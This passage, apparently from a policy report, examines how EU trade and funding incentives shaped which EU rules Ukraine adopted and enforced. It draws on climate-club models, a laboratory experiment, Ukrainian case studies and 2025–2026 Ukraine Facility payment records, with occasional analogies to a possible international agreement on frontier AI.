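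Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) found a similar divide in data on 36 countries in eastern Europe and the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. The EU's political conditions had strong effects on democracy where it offered membership, but not where it offered lesser incentives such as partnership. However, a government can lose power by holding free elections, which is not a risk when it adopts a rule on food labels. Governments might therefore adopt a fair amount of technical law in return for market access, even if they would make very few democratic reforms for it.

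The promise of EU membership lost credibility in both Turkey and North Macedonia. The EU began accession talks with Turkey in 2005 but called them "open-ended", and in surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 percent of EU respondents opposed Turkish membership. Greece blocked the start of Macedonia's talks from 2009 because of a dispute over the country's name. In both countries, early democratic progress reversed once it was clear that the EU would not reward it soon. Both governments also had domestic reasons to change course, so the timing is consistent with the model but does not prove it.

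The model was less accurate after the eastern countries joined. It predicted that compliance would slip once the EU had granted its largest reward, membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, who were in effect assessing their own model, report that compliance with single market law did not slip. They counted reasoned opinions, the formal warnings that the Commission sends before taking a member state to court, and found that most new members received fewer than most old ones between 2008 and 2015. Poland was the main exception. Studies of how member states applied directives also found no worse problems in the new members.

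One possible reason is that some governments built specialised offices for EU law before accession, and those offices kept working afterwards. A trained AI regulator might likewise keep working after the bargain that led to its creation had ended. But the new members also remained under the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Ukraine faces no such fines under its association agreement, so we can infer little from the good record of Estonia or Slovakia about what Ukraine would do once it had the access it wanted.

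### Climate clubs

So far the bargain has involved the EU and one government at a time. Some problems need many countries to act together, and each would rather leave the expense to the others. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) uses trade to address this free-riding problem in climate policy.

Nordhaus first calculates the carbon prices countries would set on their own. In a simplified model where countries differ only in size, each sets a price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions. A country with 10 percent of world output counts only a tenth of the damage it causes. The average price across the world is then the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. For the actual distribution of GDP, it is about 0.12, so countries acting alone would on average price carbon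 at roughly 12 percent of the efficient level.

Voluntary coalitions improve on this only slightly. As more countries join, the agreed price moves further above what any member would choose for itself, and leaving becomes more tempting. In Nordhaus's model, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, with an average price of 20 percent of the efficient level.

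Nordhaus's remedy is a club that penalizes countries for staying out. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and reach it through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content of the goods, so countries that would have ignored a plain appeal join to protect their exports. Nordhaus tested tariffs of up to 10 percent and found that a relatively low one brought in most countries for target prices of up to $50 per ton.

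Under an association agreement, by contrast, the EU lowers trade barriers for partners that comply and leaves them unchanged for everyone else. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, consider this approach less controversial but also weaker. Tariffs are already low, so a country would gain much less from further cuts than it would lose from an increase. The EU faced this problem with Ukraine because it had cut tariffs early.

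Barrett and Dannenberg object mainly to Nordhaus's assumption that all countries agree in advance not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. They doubt that such a promise would hold, because a country refrains from tariffs only when it expects others to do the same. Retaliation makes membership more expensive and staying out more attractive.

Their model makes the effect precise. Let N be the number of countries, g a country's gain from free-riding, and v the value of free trade with one partner compared with a trade war. If outsiders retaliate, linking trade to the public good can work only if (N − 1) × v is larger than g. Even then, joining pays only if the number of other members exceeds

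(N − 1)/2 + g/(2v)

That is always more than half of the other countries. A government that gives each of the others an even chance of joining will therefore stay out, although all of them would be better off inside. Economists call this a coordination game, in which everybody joining and nobody joining are both stable outcomes.

### Testing the link in a laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. Each player had a red card and a black card and handed in one of them each round. Handing in the red card meant contributing to the public good and handing in the black card meant free-riding, though the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. The game lasted 25 rounds, and players earned 4 cents per token.

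The groups played two games. In the unlinked game, everyone received the full benefit of free trade whichever cards they handed in, and a black card always earned a player 3 tokens more than a red one. In the linked game, players who handed in different cards lost the benefit of trading with each other. The researchers also varied how much that trade was worth. When it was worth a lot, red earned more once three of the other four players chose it (17 tokens against 14). When it was worth little, red earned more only if all four did (14 against 13).

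Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on which game to play, with five rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, one vote imposed the linked game on the whole group. The multilateral rule required three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was not, and those who had voted for the linked game then had to play red. Each combination had 20 groups.

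| Value of trade | Rule for linking | Groups that linked, first and last vote | Red cards after last vote, linked groups | Red cards after last vote, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unilateral | 80%, then 80% | 94% | about 79% |
| High | Multilateral | 50%, then 95% | 99% | about 96% |
| Low | Unilateral | 100%, then 75% | 72% | about 59% |
| Low | Multilateral | 40%, then 75% | 100% | about 81% |

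In the opening rounds, between 40 and 46 percent of the cards were red. The linked groups later did far better than the unlinked ones, but part of that gap may be because cooperative groups were more willing to link. The last column is a weighted average of Barrett and Dannenberg's figures that includes every group, which avoids this problem. It still shows a clear advantage for the multilateral rule, especially when trade was worth little.

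The unilateral rule got groups to try linking sooner, but it was risky. When trade was worth little, all 20 groups tried the linked game, but fewer than half coordinated on red. In 15 of 18 cases, groups that failed either kept failing or returned to the unlinked game. Under the multilateral rule, hesitant groups lost some time but could still link successfully later.

Other groups voted by majority without any commitment to play red, and they did no better than groups under the unilateral rule. The binding promise therefore seems to have mattered more than the vote. This suggests that a trade agreement with AI duties should take effect only when enough states have joined, and then bind them.

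The design leaves out much of what makes the EU's bargain difficult. The five players were identical, whereas Ukraine needs the EU market far more than the EU needs Ukraine's. Each student decided alone and within minutes, with no parliament to persuade and no industry to compensate. Everyone could see every card, but the EU has to send inspectors to learn whether a farm or an AI developer follows a rule. Most importantly, a player could not hand in part of a red card, which ruled out selective adoption. The high rates of cooperation therefore do not show whether states would keep all of their promises or only the easy ones.

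Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge some of these limits, including the identical players and the lack of a proper model of trade. They also assumed that trade cooperation would survive in the unlinked game, so the experiment cannot show how often a failed attempt to link would lead to a trade war. The journal version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), still compares the unilateral and multilateral approaches and warns that unilateral linking is unreliable even at best.

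Related experiments also suggest that the rules for joining a coalition matter a great deal. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm let players form coalitions without any trade penalty, and the results supported theorists' pessimism about voluntary membership. When all players had to negotiate a common minimum contribution, groups often came close to the best possible outcome. No one can force states to negotiate in this way, which is why trade penalties are tempting.

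The choice of game also matters, because a result from one game may not hold in another. Casari and Tavoni (2024) list several games that researchers have used to model climate clubs, including the stag hunt, in which cooperating benefits a player only if others cooperate too, and games in which a group must reach a fixed threshold. Nobody knows which of these an agreement on frontier AI would most resemble.

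Few real clubs of this kind exist. According to *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements*, researchers often treat environmental clubs as a promising theory without real examples, although many environmental treaties contain trade provisions. Barrett and Dannenberg identify the Montreal Protocol as a strong candidate because it bans trade in ozone-destroying CFCs between members and non-members. They cite work by the economist Ulrich Wagner showing that, because of this ban, early ratification by some countries led others to ratify. The protocol also set a minimum number of participants, much like the multilateral vote in the laboratory.

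## Case studies of which EU rules Ukraine adopted and applied

Since the mid-1990s, Ukraine has kept only some of its promises to follow EU law, and several political scientists have tried to explain which ones it kept. Most of them compared policy fields within the country. Ukraine's president, parliament and hopes of joining the EU were the same for subsidies as for share trading, so they cannot explain a difference between those two fields.

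The studies share some weaknesses. They cover one country and a few fields, and they rely on interviews with officials, advisers and aid donors, many of whom were describing their own work. Most of the events took place before the trade part of the association agreement applied, so Ukraine was not yet responding to the agreement's staged market opening. At the time, Ukraine faced low EU tariffs on machinery and hoped for a better deal, and any firm that met foreign markets' standards could sell there.

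### Shareholders' rights and technical standards

*Organizing Regulatory Convergence Outside the EU* (Langbein 2011) compares two fields in which Ukrainian law was about equally far from EU law in the mid-1990s. It follows both until 2011, using official documents, earlier research and interviews conducted mostly in Kyiv.

In the mid-1990s, Ukrainian shareholders had no effective right to information about their company and no right to sell their shares back at the market price, and no public body supervised the stock market. By 2008, Ukraine had a securities commission, a stock exchange owned by market participants, and a new joint-stock company law that the European Commission considered fully in line with EU directives.

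Technical standards govern how firms design and test industrial goods. EU law makes safety requirements mandatory but leaves it to voluntary standards to describe how to meet them, and it divides the work among manufacturers, testing bodies and public inspectors. Ukraine had inherited mandatory Soviet standards and a single state agency, the DSSU, that wrote standards, certified products and inspected them. In 2005, the DSSU and the Commission signed an action plan listing the EU directives that Ukraine was to follow. Ukraine had selected the EU model for the whole field, but parliament enacted only parts of it. At the end of 2011, the DSSU still did most of the standard-setting, certification and inspection.

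This is the reverse of what Lavenex and Schimmelfennig's theory predicts. They argued that countries outside the EU adopt its rules more readily when the rules are precise, binding and legitimate. Technical standards had an action plan with a timetable, while shareholders' rights did not. Clear conditions may help a government that already wants to comply, but in this case they did not make the government want to.

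Langbein attributes the better result in shareholders' rights to a combination of market access and widely spread help. USAID, the American aid agency, trained brokers, organised them into an association and helped them set up their exchange in 1996. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, trained about 13 percent of Ukraine's active corporations between 1997 and 2002. A task force of regulators, brokers, lawyers and foreign experts then drafted a company law, using translated EU directives as a template.

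Parliament rejected that draft in 2001. Managers and owners of companies whose shares did not trade publicly dominated the chamber, and they gained more from keeping control of privatised assets than from attracting investors. By 2008, most of the assets had owners and the economy had grown. Large holding companies wanted to raise money in Warsaw, Frankfurt or London, whose exchanges required disclosure and fair treatment of shareholders. A former lawyer of Rinat Akhmetov, one of Ukraine's leading businessmen, chaired the committee that revised the second bill, and it passed with 358 of 450 votes.

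The 2001 defeat is the best evidence for Langbein's claim that help achieves little unless powerful people value market access more than the old rules. But foreign exchanges had offered the same access all along, and the owners became more interested in it without any new offer from the EU. The reward also came from the exchanges, which judged a company seeking a listing by its own conduct and did not wait for Ukraine's parliament to change the law. The mining company Ferrexpo listed in London in 2007, a year before the law passed. This is closer to the Brussels effect than to a bargain between the EU and a state.

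Langbein judged "full compliance" by whether Ukraine had enacted the rules and set up the right bodies, and did not assess enforcement. The law took effect only in April 2009 and gave existing companies two years to adapt, so it was too early to say whether it protected anyone.

The brokers had also asked parliament to abolish closed joint-stock companies, but the committee required only those with more than 100 shareholders to become public. This won over deputies who represented large holdings with few shareholders. The EU directives at issue mainly protect investors in publicly traded companies, so the law could match them while leaving many firms closed.

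### Two laws that changed little

Suppose a shop in Kyiv in late 2011 was selling an electric heater that could catch fire. Under the EU model, the inspectors who take such a product off the market work separately from whoever certified it. Ukraine's parliament passed a law to create this separation in December 2010. The law had little effect, for reasons that Langbein traces:

1. The law was due to take effect in April 2011, but it depended on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that a government issues to put an act into practice. Such rules typically settle which office inspects which goods and how it orders a recall.
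2. The DSSU stood to lose its oversight of products, and large manufacturers feared more competition from imports. Both resisted the drafting of these rules.
3. Without the rules, the new system could not start, and the DSSU kept most of its old tasks. The agency responsible for the heater's certification would also have been responsible for finding fault with it.

In an earlier reform in 2002, Ukraine set up a separate agency for accreditation, which means checking that testing laboratories are competent. But the DSSU's leaders made sure they kept their power under an older law to appoint certification bodies. A laboratory could therefore satisfy the new agency and still depend on the DSSU for its appointment. This weakened the new agency while letting the DSSU show European partners that it was reforming.

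Anyone counting enacted laws would have credited Ukraine with both reforms. The first problem continued after the period Langbein studied. According to the University of Agder's *On the road to sustainable rebuilding and EU membership*, Ukraine passed a law on urban waste-water treatment during the full-scale war, but the organisations concerned cannot fully apply it until Ukraine adopts numerous by-laws.

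The DSSU stood to lose both its authority and the bribes its staff could take from producers and importers who wanted faster service and fewer inspections. Industry was divided. Meeting EU standards added about 4 percent to production costs for small firms that exported machine parts, but 12.3 percent for makers of heavy machinery. The heavy machinery makers sold mostly at home or in former Soviet republics that accepted Ukrainian certificates, and they had allies or seats in parliament. Between 2001 and 2007, on average, Russia bought 42 percent of Ukraine's machinery exports and the EU bought 29 percent.

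### Help for firms and regulators

The EU was the main donor in technical standards, and its help went almost entirely to state bodies. Two of its efforts produced results, but only within those bodies. From 2000, European experts advised the DSSU and the economy ministry. They found allies in the DSSU's accreditation department, whose staff expected to gain power if a separate agency were created. A later project supported UkrTest, a testing institute under the DSSU, which by 2006 had gained the right to assess some electrical products against EU requirements.

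Nobody gave similar help to the small exporters, who wanted reform but had no organisation to represent them, or tried to change the minds of the heavy machinery producers. Langbein calls this kind of help "dyadic", because it is between two parties, and contrasts it with the "multiplex" help that reached brokers, companies, lawyers and regulators in the shareholders' rights case. The proposed lesson is that market access works best when donors also strengthen the firms and agencies that will demand, write and enforce the new rules.

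That is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the help. The owners who blocked the company law in 2001 later wanted foreign capital, whereas the heavy machinery producers never came to need the EU market. Training might not have persuaded a firm facing costs of 12.3 percent to support reform. Langbein acknowledges that two cases do not allow generalisation. Langbein's longer thesis, *Patterns of transnationalization and regulatory change beyond the EU* (2010), adds telecommunications and food safety and reaches a similar conclusion. It also finds that adoption is high only when the EU unambiguously ties market access to its rules. Half of the thesis's sample is the same two areas, corporate governance and technical regulation, so it is only partly an independent test.

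A larger set of cases comes from Twinning, an EU programme that sends civil servants from member states to work with their counterparts in a partner country for up to three years. Panchuk (2019), in *Effectiveness of EU Transgovernmental Cooperation in the Neighbourhood*, compares 32 Twinning projects that ran in Ukraine between 2007 and 2016, in fields ranging from energy to statistics. Most of the evidence comes from 45 interviews with people who had designed, run or evaluated the projects.

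Panchuk coded each project on four conditions: how politicised the sector was, whether the EU attached rewards to reform there, how well the project fitted the needs and capacities of the Ukrainian office, and how well the two sides communicated. Panchuk then used qualitative comparative analysis to find conditions that the successful projects shared. Only a good fit was necessary for success. Market access was therefore not a general requirement for change, although it may have been one for the more contested reforms that Langbein studied.

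Panchuk's doctoral dissertation, *EU Transgovernmental Cooperation through Twinning in the Eastern Neighbourhood*, finds that EU rewards mattered more for changes in the law, while good communication and low political stakes mattered more for changes inside the organisation. In effective projects, practice changed at least as much as the law, which contradicts the usual view that laws are adopted but not applied.

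The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because a project counted as effective if it brought about either legal or organisational change. Organisational change could mean a new database or a better accounting method, which often needs no act of parliament and threatens nobody's income. These improvements show that officials can learn from other officials, but not that a regulator with this training could overcome opposition from industry.

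A less advanced model could also fit Ukraine better. A Danish official who worked on a statistics project told Panchuk that the Nordic countries considered the French system about 20 years behind their own, but that it was closer to Ukraine's. Officials from Poland and the Baltic states had a similar advantage because their countries had recently reformed Soviet-style administrations. Even so, Panchuk and Bossuyt (2018), who drew on 50 interviews, concluded that Twinning in Ukraine had "punched below its weight", partly because of its design and partly because of politics in Ukraine and the EU.

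### Subsidies and foreign policy

In Ukraine, some owners of large companies could block reforms without holding office, through allies in parliament and the presidency. Dimitrova and Dragneva (2013), in *Shaping Convergence with the EU in Foreign Policy and State Aid*, call these owners informal veto players and compare state aid, where EU rules threatened the owners' income, with foreign policy, where most EU requests did them little harm. The study focuses on the years up to 2011 and uses official reports on legal alignment, parliamentary records, data on sanctions and earlier research.

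State aid is public support, such as subsidies, tax breaks and loan guarantees, for selected firms. The EU restricts such aid because it can give those firms an unfair advantage. About 70 percent of Ukraine's aid went to particular industries, compared with an EU average of 24 percent, and the main recipients at various times included steel, car manufacturing and energy. In its 1994 partnership agreement, Ukraine had promised to bring its competition law closer to the EU's.

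Dimitrova and Dragneva compare Ukrainian law with eleven EU provisions on state aid and find that it partly matched six and did not match the other five. The missing provisions include Article 88 of the EU's treaty at the time and Regulation 659/1999, which set out how the Commission reviews aid and recovers unlawful payments. Ukraine had thus adopted some of the definitions and categories without the procedures for stopping a payment. State bodies were supposed to consult the Anti-Monopoly Committee, the competition authority, but it had very weak powers to prohibit or recover aid. Nobody kept a full record of the aid and its recipients.

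Even the partial matches may overstate how much EU law Ukraine adopted. One of them is between the Labour Code of 1971 and an EU regulation on employment aid from 2002. Later amendments to the code might explain some of the overlap, but such a match can arise without anyone having tried to copy EU law.

In 2004 the government proposed a state aid law that closely followed EU rules, but parliament failed to pass it that December. Some deputies had misunderstood its purpose. The Communists backed it because they thought it would secure state support for industry, while the reformer Viktor Pynzenyk said it should be called a law "about the legality of corruption". An attempt to amend the competition law in 2007 also failed.

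The parties also fought over the Anti-Monopoly Committee. In 2008 the prime minister tried to replace its chairman, but the Party of Regions, backed by several large business groups, blocked one nominee after another. In April 2010, after the party had won the presidency, the same chairman, by then a party member, returned to the post. An EU-style law would have had little effect while allies of the aid recipients controlled the committee.

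In foreign policy, the EU mainly asked Ukraine to endorse its statements and join its sanctions. Ukraine endorsed 92 percent of the statements in 2007. But under both the pro-Western president Viktor Yushchenko and his successor, Viktor Yanukovych, it repeatedly declined to join sanctions against officials in Belarus, a neighbour with which it had close ties. Of the six groups of sanctions measures in a list from 2011, Ukraine joined only the one on terrorism. Moldova and Armenia joined four of the five groups that Ukraine declined, all but those on Belarus.

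The 92 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how far Ukraine followed the EU, because a statement about a distant country counts as much as a measure against a neighbour. As Dimitrova and Dragneva point out, endorsing a statement is easy when a government has no position of its own on the subject.

Dimitrova and Dragneva conclude that rewards in a single sector can work if the rule doesn't weaken the owners' hold on the state. If it does, the owners will give up the sectoral gain to protect that hold. They also mention company law as a field where such interests prevailed, although Langbein treats shareholders' rights as a success. The disagreement may come partly from timing and scope, since Langbein judges one law after it passed, while Dimitrova and Dragneva refer to the longer struggle over company law. Akhmetov's former lawyer helped the company law through parliament, but Akhmetov's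 allies in the Party of Regions were among those who opposed independent control of state aid. Labelling a businessman or a party as simply for or against EU law is therefore misleading.

### Environmental and climate rules

Outcomes can differ even among policies handled by one ministry, so an average for environmental policy would hide most of the variation. In *Selective Adoption of EU Environmental Norms in Ukraine*, Buzogány (2013) compares four branches of environmental policy and finds that the outcome in each depended on the combination of domestic opponents, rewards tied to that policy, and outside help.

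*Explaining Policy Change in the European Union's Eastern Neighbourhood* (Langbein and Börzel, 2013) introduces the journal issue that carried this study and the one on state aid. It argues that countries do adopt EU policies despite high costs, limited capacity and no prospect of membership. This is compatible with Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's less hopeful finding that adoption was limited and selective without a membership offer, because almost every success in the Ukrainian studies was partial.

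More recently, Ukraine has begun to follow EU climate policy before the EU requires it. Shyrokykh's *Ukraine and the European Green Deal* summarises research with Olga Melen-Zabramna that distinguishes two motives. Ukraine carries out its duties under the association agreement because it wants to join the EU (an instrumental motive). It aligns with the Green Deal, the EU's programme for climate neutrality by 2050, because it expects to need this later for membership and post-war reconstruction (an anticipatory motive). The Green Deal was not a formal condition of accession when Shyrokykh wrote.

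Anticipatory compliance still depends on incentives, since the government complies in the hope of a future reward. So far, Ukraine has moved faster on plans than on measurement. In 2023, parliament adopted an action plan with steps towards the Green Deal, but the government had postponed the emissions reports first due in 2022 under a system mandatory since 2021. The war is an obvious reason for the delay, but it may also be easier to adopt a plan that commits nobody to a particular cut than to require reports that show which plants pollute.

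A rule can also lose its effect after several years in force. Since 2017, Ukrainian law has required developers of large projects to publish an environmental impact assessment and let the public comment on it. According to Yelyzaveta Aleksyeyeva and Anne Pintsch's chapter in Rabinovych and Pintsch's *Ukraine's Thorny Path to the EU* (2025), the environment ministry closed the online register of assessments after the full-scale invasion in 2022 and, for pre-war cases, stopped supplying documents even on request. It classified the locations of fish farms and leisure facilities as well as those of military plants.

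Aleksyeyeva and Pintsch accept that a country at war may hide the location of a military factory, but argue that the ministry could have protected such information by asking users to identify themselves or blacking out sensitive passages. Aleksyeyeva works for an environmental NGO, so this is not a neutral account. But in June 2023 the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, took the similar view that a government at war could withhold a project's precise location but had to give the general one. Ukrainian NGOs campaigned for the same change, and parliament largely restored access from December 2023.

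The episode shows that domestic groups can win back a right when an international body supports them, and that a ministry can easily apply a sound security argument too broadly.

Other environmental laws have yet to pass. Ukraine has postponed legislation on Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected nature sites, although an accession benchmark requires it. The Ukrainian NGO Environment-People-Law estimates that fully implementing the law would take about six years after adoption. The delay also affects other EU environmental rules that build on this legislation.

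### Recurring forms of partial adoption

The same few patterns appear in very different fields. Some can be found by reading the law, but finding others requires checking how the rule works in practice.

| Form | Ukrainian example | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A law without the by-laws it needs | Product inspections, 2010 | Ask for the by-laws and the name of the office that applies them |
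| A new law beside an older one that contradicts it | Accreditation agency, 2002 | Search for other laws that give the same power to someone else |
| Definitions without enforcement powers | State aid | Ask whether any authority can block or recover a payment |
| A regulator controlled by those it should supervise | Anti-Monopoly Committee, 2010 | Look at who appoints and dismisses its leaders |
| Compliance except where it is costly | Sanctions against Belarus | Examine the exceptions before the percentage |
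| Suspension of a rule already in force | Environmental register, 2022 | Repeat the check after the reward has been paid |

An article-by-article comparison of a Ukrainian law with the EU original would reliably reveal only the third of these. Such comparisons are common because a lawyer can do them from a desk. The other checks require access to by-laws, appointments or files, and the cooperation of officials who may be unwilling to help.

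Opponents of a reform can also switch from blocking a law to blocking its application. In April 2008, the DSSU and the heavy machinery producers persuaded parliament to reject the bills that would have broken up the agency's monopoly. They lost the vote on product inspections in December 2010 but prevented the drafting of the by-laws, with much the same result. In this case, the opponents were at least as effective after the law passed, when fewer people were watching, as they were at the voting stage, where researchers usually look for veto players.

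## What compliance scores, payments and audits show since 2014

Ukraine's government publishes its own score for how much of the association agreement it has carried out. The score was 54 percent at the end of 2020, 63 percent a year later and 72 percent at the end of 2022. It comes from an online tracker called Pulse of the Agreement, which follows the government's progress on tasks in an action plan it wrote itself.

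A count of completed tasks rises fastest when ministries do the easy ones first. The hypothetical state that the EU asked to adopt ten rules, costing from 1 to 10 units each, would score 50 percent if it adopted the five cheapest, after bearing 15 of the 55 units of cost (27 percent). If it passed all ten laws and enforced none, it could report 100 percent after bearing 11 units (20 percent).

Public consultation in Ukraine comes close to the second case. The European Commission's *Ukraine 2025 Report* (2025) records that Ukraine adopted three laws to give citizens and civil society groups more say in policymaking. A tally of enacted laws would count all three as done. But the Commission adds that Ukraine will need to take steps to implement them once martial law ends, and nobody knows when that will be. The war is a fair reason for the delay, but until the laws are implemented, a high legal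 score in this field gives almost no information about whether ministries listen to anyone before they draft bills.

### The Commission's ratings

The Commission rates candidate countries on two verbal scales. The first describes how ready a country is for membership in a given field and has five grades: early stage, some preparation, moderate preparation, good preparation and well advanced. The second describes change over the past year, from backsliding through no, limited, some and good progress to very good progress. Officials can also choose a grade in between. They draw on material from the candidate's government, the member states, international organisations and NGOs, so self-interest biases these ratings less than it does Ukraine's own percentages.

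The table compares the 2025 ratings for Ukraine with those in the European Commission's *Republic of Moldova 2025 Report* (2025). Both sets of ratings cover the year to 1 September 2025.

| Field | Ukraine: readiness | Ukraine: progress | Moldova: readiness | Moldova: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | Between some and moderate | Good | Some | Some |
| Judiciary | Some | Some | Some | Good |
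| Fight against corruption | Some | Limited | Some | Some |

A country can make good progress and remain near the bottom of the readiness scale, as Moldova did with its courts. It vetted and appointed senior judges and prosecutors, but trials still took too long and appointments to the Supreme Court were unfinished. Headlines about "good progress" are therefore easy to misread. Turning the grades into numbers and averaging them is not much better, because nothing suggests that the step from "early stage" to "some" is the same size as the step from "good" to "well advanced".

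A yearly grade can also hide a sharp reversal. In July 2025, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that put the country's two specialised anti-corruption agencies under the authority of the prosecutor general, a political appointee. After street protests and objections from abroad, it quickly restored their independence. The Commission wrote that this and other developments "cast doubts on Ukraine's commitment to its anti-corruption agenda", yet it rated the year as limited progress, two grades above backsliding. The rating is defensible because the agencies had kept investigating senior officials and ended the period with their independence intact. But the grade alone doesn't show that parliament could remove the agencies' safeguards in a single vote. That vulnerability matters more than the year's average for a regulator that has to tell a powerful AI developer to stop.

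In its next report, of 4 November 2026, the Commission praised Ukraine's direction but criticised its pace. It named Ukraine a frontrunner, together with Moldova, Montenegro and Albania, and found good or some progress in dozens of places. But it found only limited progress on the country's rule-of-law roadmap and none in aligning its legislation on organised crime (Powers, 2026, *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms*). Ukraine's parliament had passed no law that significantly strengthened the anti-corruption framework, and a ten-point reform plan agreed in December 2025 was "mostly outstanding".

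Accession talks are a stricter measure, because the EU closes a negotiating chapter only when the member states agree that the candidate has met its conditions. Ukraine wants to close all 33 chapters by the end of 2028. The Commission estimates that Ukraine could close seven by the end of 2027, which would leave 26 for the final year. Montenegro, which began its talks in 2012, has provisionally closed 21, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026).

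Diplomacy affects how the Commission words these reports. In *Єврокомісія відзначає сповільнення роботи українського парламенту*, Степаненко reported for Radio Liberty that a September 2026 draft noted a slowdown in the Ukrainian parliament's work. Степаненко later reported, in *Єврокомісія вилучила з Пакету розширення згадку про сповільнення реформ в Україні*, that the Commission had removed a mention of slowing reforms from the package before publication. A senior EU official, speaking anonymously, stressed that the assessment of Ukraine was positive. The edit does not prove that anyone changed a grade, and the Commission still wrote in the published text that reforms must accelerate. But the Commission both assesses Ukraine and advocates its membership, and these roles conflict.

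### How the Ukraine Facility pays for reforms

Payment records are harder to soften than written assessments, because someone has to decide on a sum. The Ukraine Facility is an EU programme of €50 billion in grants and loans for 2024 to 2027. About €39 billion of this is for the Ukrainian state budget, according to *Україна отримала від ЄС майже €8 млрд у межах Ukraine Facility* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian news aggregator h.ua. The Ukraine Plan, a reform programme that the EU approved in May 2024, lists the reforms and investments that release the money. Each of these "steps" has a due date.

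1. Ukraine requests an instalment and submits evidence for each step it says it has completed.
2. The Commission judges the steps one by one and proposes a sum.
3. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approves the payment, and the Commission transfers the money.
4. The EU holds back the money for steps that Ukraine missed. Ukraine can still collect it by completing them later, but it can eventually lose it.

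The process can be quick. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) records that Ukraine requested the sixth instalment on 31 October 2025. Ukraine received the money before the end of the year.

By September 2026, Ukraine had completed 84 of the 95 steps then due, or about 88 percent, according to a Council statement quoted in BlackSeaNews' *ЄС схвалив виділення Україні близько 3 млрд євро за реформи*. This is a better record than the enlargement reports would suggest, partly because the Ukrainian government drew up the plan itself and had reason to include steps it thought it could complete. The Commission's reports, by contrast, compare Ukraine with everything membership requires.

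The payments have grown much faster than the reforms. The "Support Loan" in the table is a separate EU loan to Ukraine of up to €90 billion, agreed in February 2026. The EU now pays out part of it through the Facility.

| Instalment | Paid | Total | From the Support Loan | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | November 2025 | over €1.8 billion | none | over €1.8 billion |
| Sixth | December 2025 | €2.3 billion | none | €2.3 billion |
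| Seventh | May 2026 | almost €2.8 billion | none | almost €2.8 billion |
| Eighth | October 2026 | €2.9 billion | almost €0.8 billion | about €2.1 billion |
| Ninth | November 2026 | €7.9 billion | €5.1 billion | about €2.8 billion |

The ninth instalment was the programme's largest, but most of it came from the additional loan. Without the loan, it was about the same size as the payment in May. The amount the EU pays in a given month is therefore a poor guide to how much Ukraine has reformed.

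### What Ukraine missed in the ninth instalment

Ukraine completed 16 of the 18 steps due for this instalment. It had appointed supervisory boards with a majority of independent members at only 10 state-owned companies instead of the required 15, and the government had not adopted a roadmap for gradually liberalising the gas and electricity markets.

The Commission proposed €8.04 billion, €264.6 million less than Ukraine had requested, a cut of about 3 percent for missing 11 percent of the steps. According to h.ua's *Єврокомісія запропонувала виділити Україні 8,04 млрд євро за Ukraine Facility* (2026), the Commission reduced the cut by giving partial credit for the ten boards and counting a step from the tenth instalment that Ukraine had completed early. Without these two adjustments, worth €529.4 million together, the cut would have been almost €800 million, or close to 10 percent.

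Partial credit is sensible, because ten independent boards are worth having even if five are missing. The early step, asking the International Atomic Energy Agency to send a mission to review how Ukraine regulates nuclear and radiation safety, is harder to defend as an offset. Sending a request is easy for a government, and the difficult part comes when the reviewers report their findings. By contrast, each independent board takes some control of a state company away from whoever had it before. An AI agreement with a similar payment scheme would need to pay less for inviting outside evaluators than for acting on their results.

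Officials said the same payment rewarded "more than 20" steps, a figure that also appears in The Brussels Times' *EU announces record €8 billion aid for Ukraine amid reform demands* (2026). This number is probably higher because it includes steps from other instalments. The payment included €298.7 million for the fourth instalment, €368 million for the seventh and €95.5 million for the eighth, all for reforms that Ukraine had finished late.

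So the EU's usual penalty has been delay. In June 2026, Абрамович reported in *Україна може вперше втратити частину допомоги ЄС через невиконані реформи* that Ukraine might permanently lose almost €300 million from the fourth instalment and more than €380 million from the fifth, which would be its first permanent loss. The first sum closely matches what the Commission released in November, about sixteen months after the Council dealt with the rest of the fourth instalment. The breakdown of that payment includes nothing for the fifth.

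The threat of permanent loss may have helped complete the overdue reform. But Ukraine also got a new prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, in July 2026, and the Commission noticed a renewed focus on reforms afterwards. The payment record alone cannot show which mattered more.

Larger warnings have so far proved too pessimistic. On 7 October 2026, former deputy foreign minister Lana Zerkal warned that reform delays could cost Ukraine more than €20 billion in EU aid that year, according to NV's *Ukraine risks losing €20B in EU aid over reform delays, diplomat warns*. In November, the EU paid the ninth instalment and several billion more under the Support Loan. After the ninth instalment, €15.7 billion remained available for the last six weeks of the year, so Ukraine could still lose some of the aid.

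In the external incentives model's terms, the EU's threat to withhold money is credible for a single step but much less so for the whole programme, because everyone involved knows that the EU does not want Ukraine's budget to collapse during the war. Attaching a separate payment to each step lets the EU withhold a few hundred million euros without endangering the state. But it also lets a government decide that a particular reform isn't worth the money. The outstanding reforms tend to be ones that would reduce the control of people in power. According to Powers, for example, the Commission is concerned about Ukraine's "continued resistance" to involving independent international experts in nominating judges.

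### Similar programmes elsewhere

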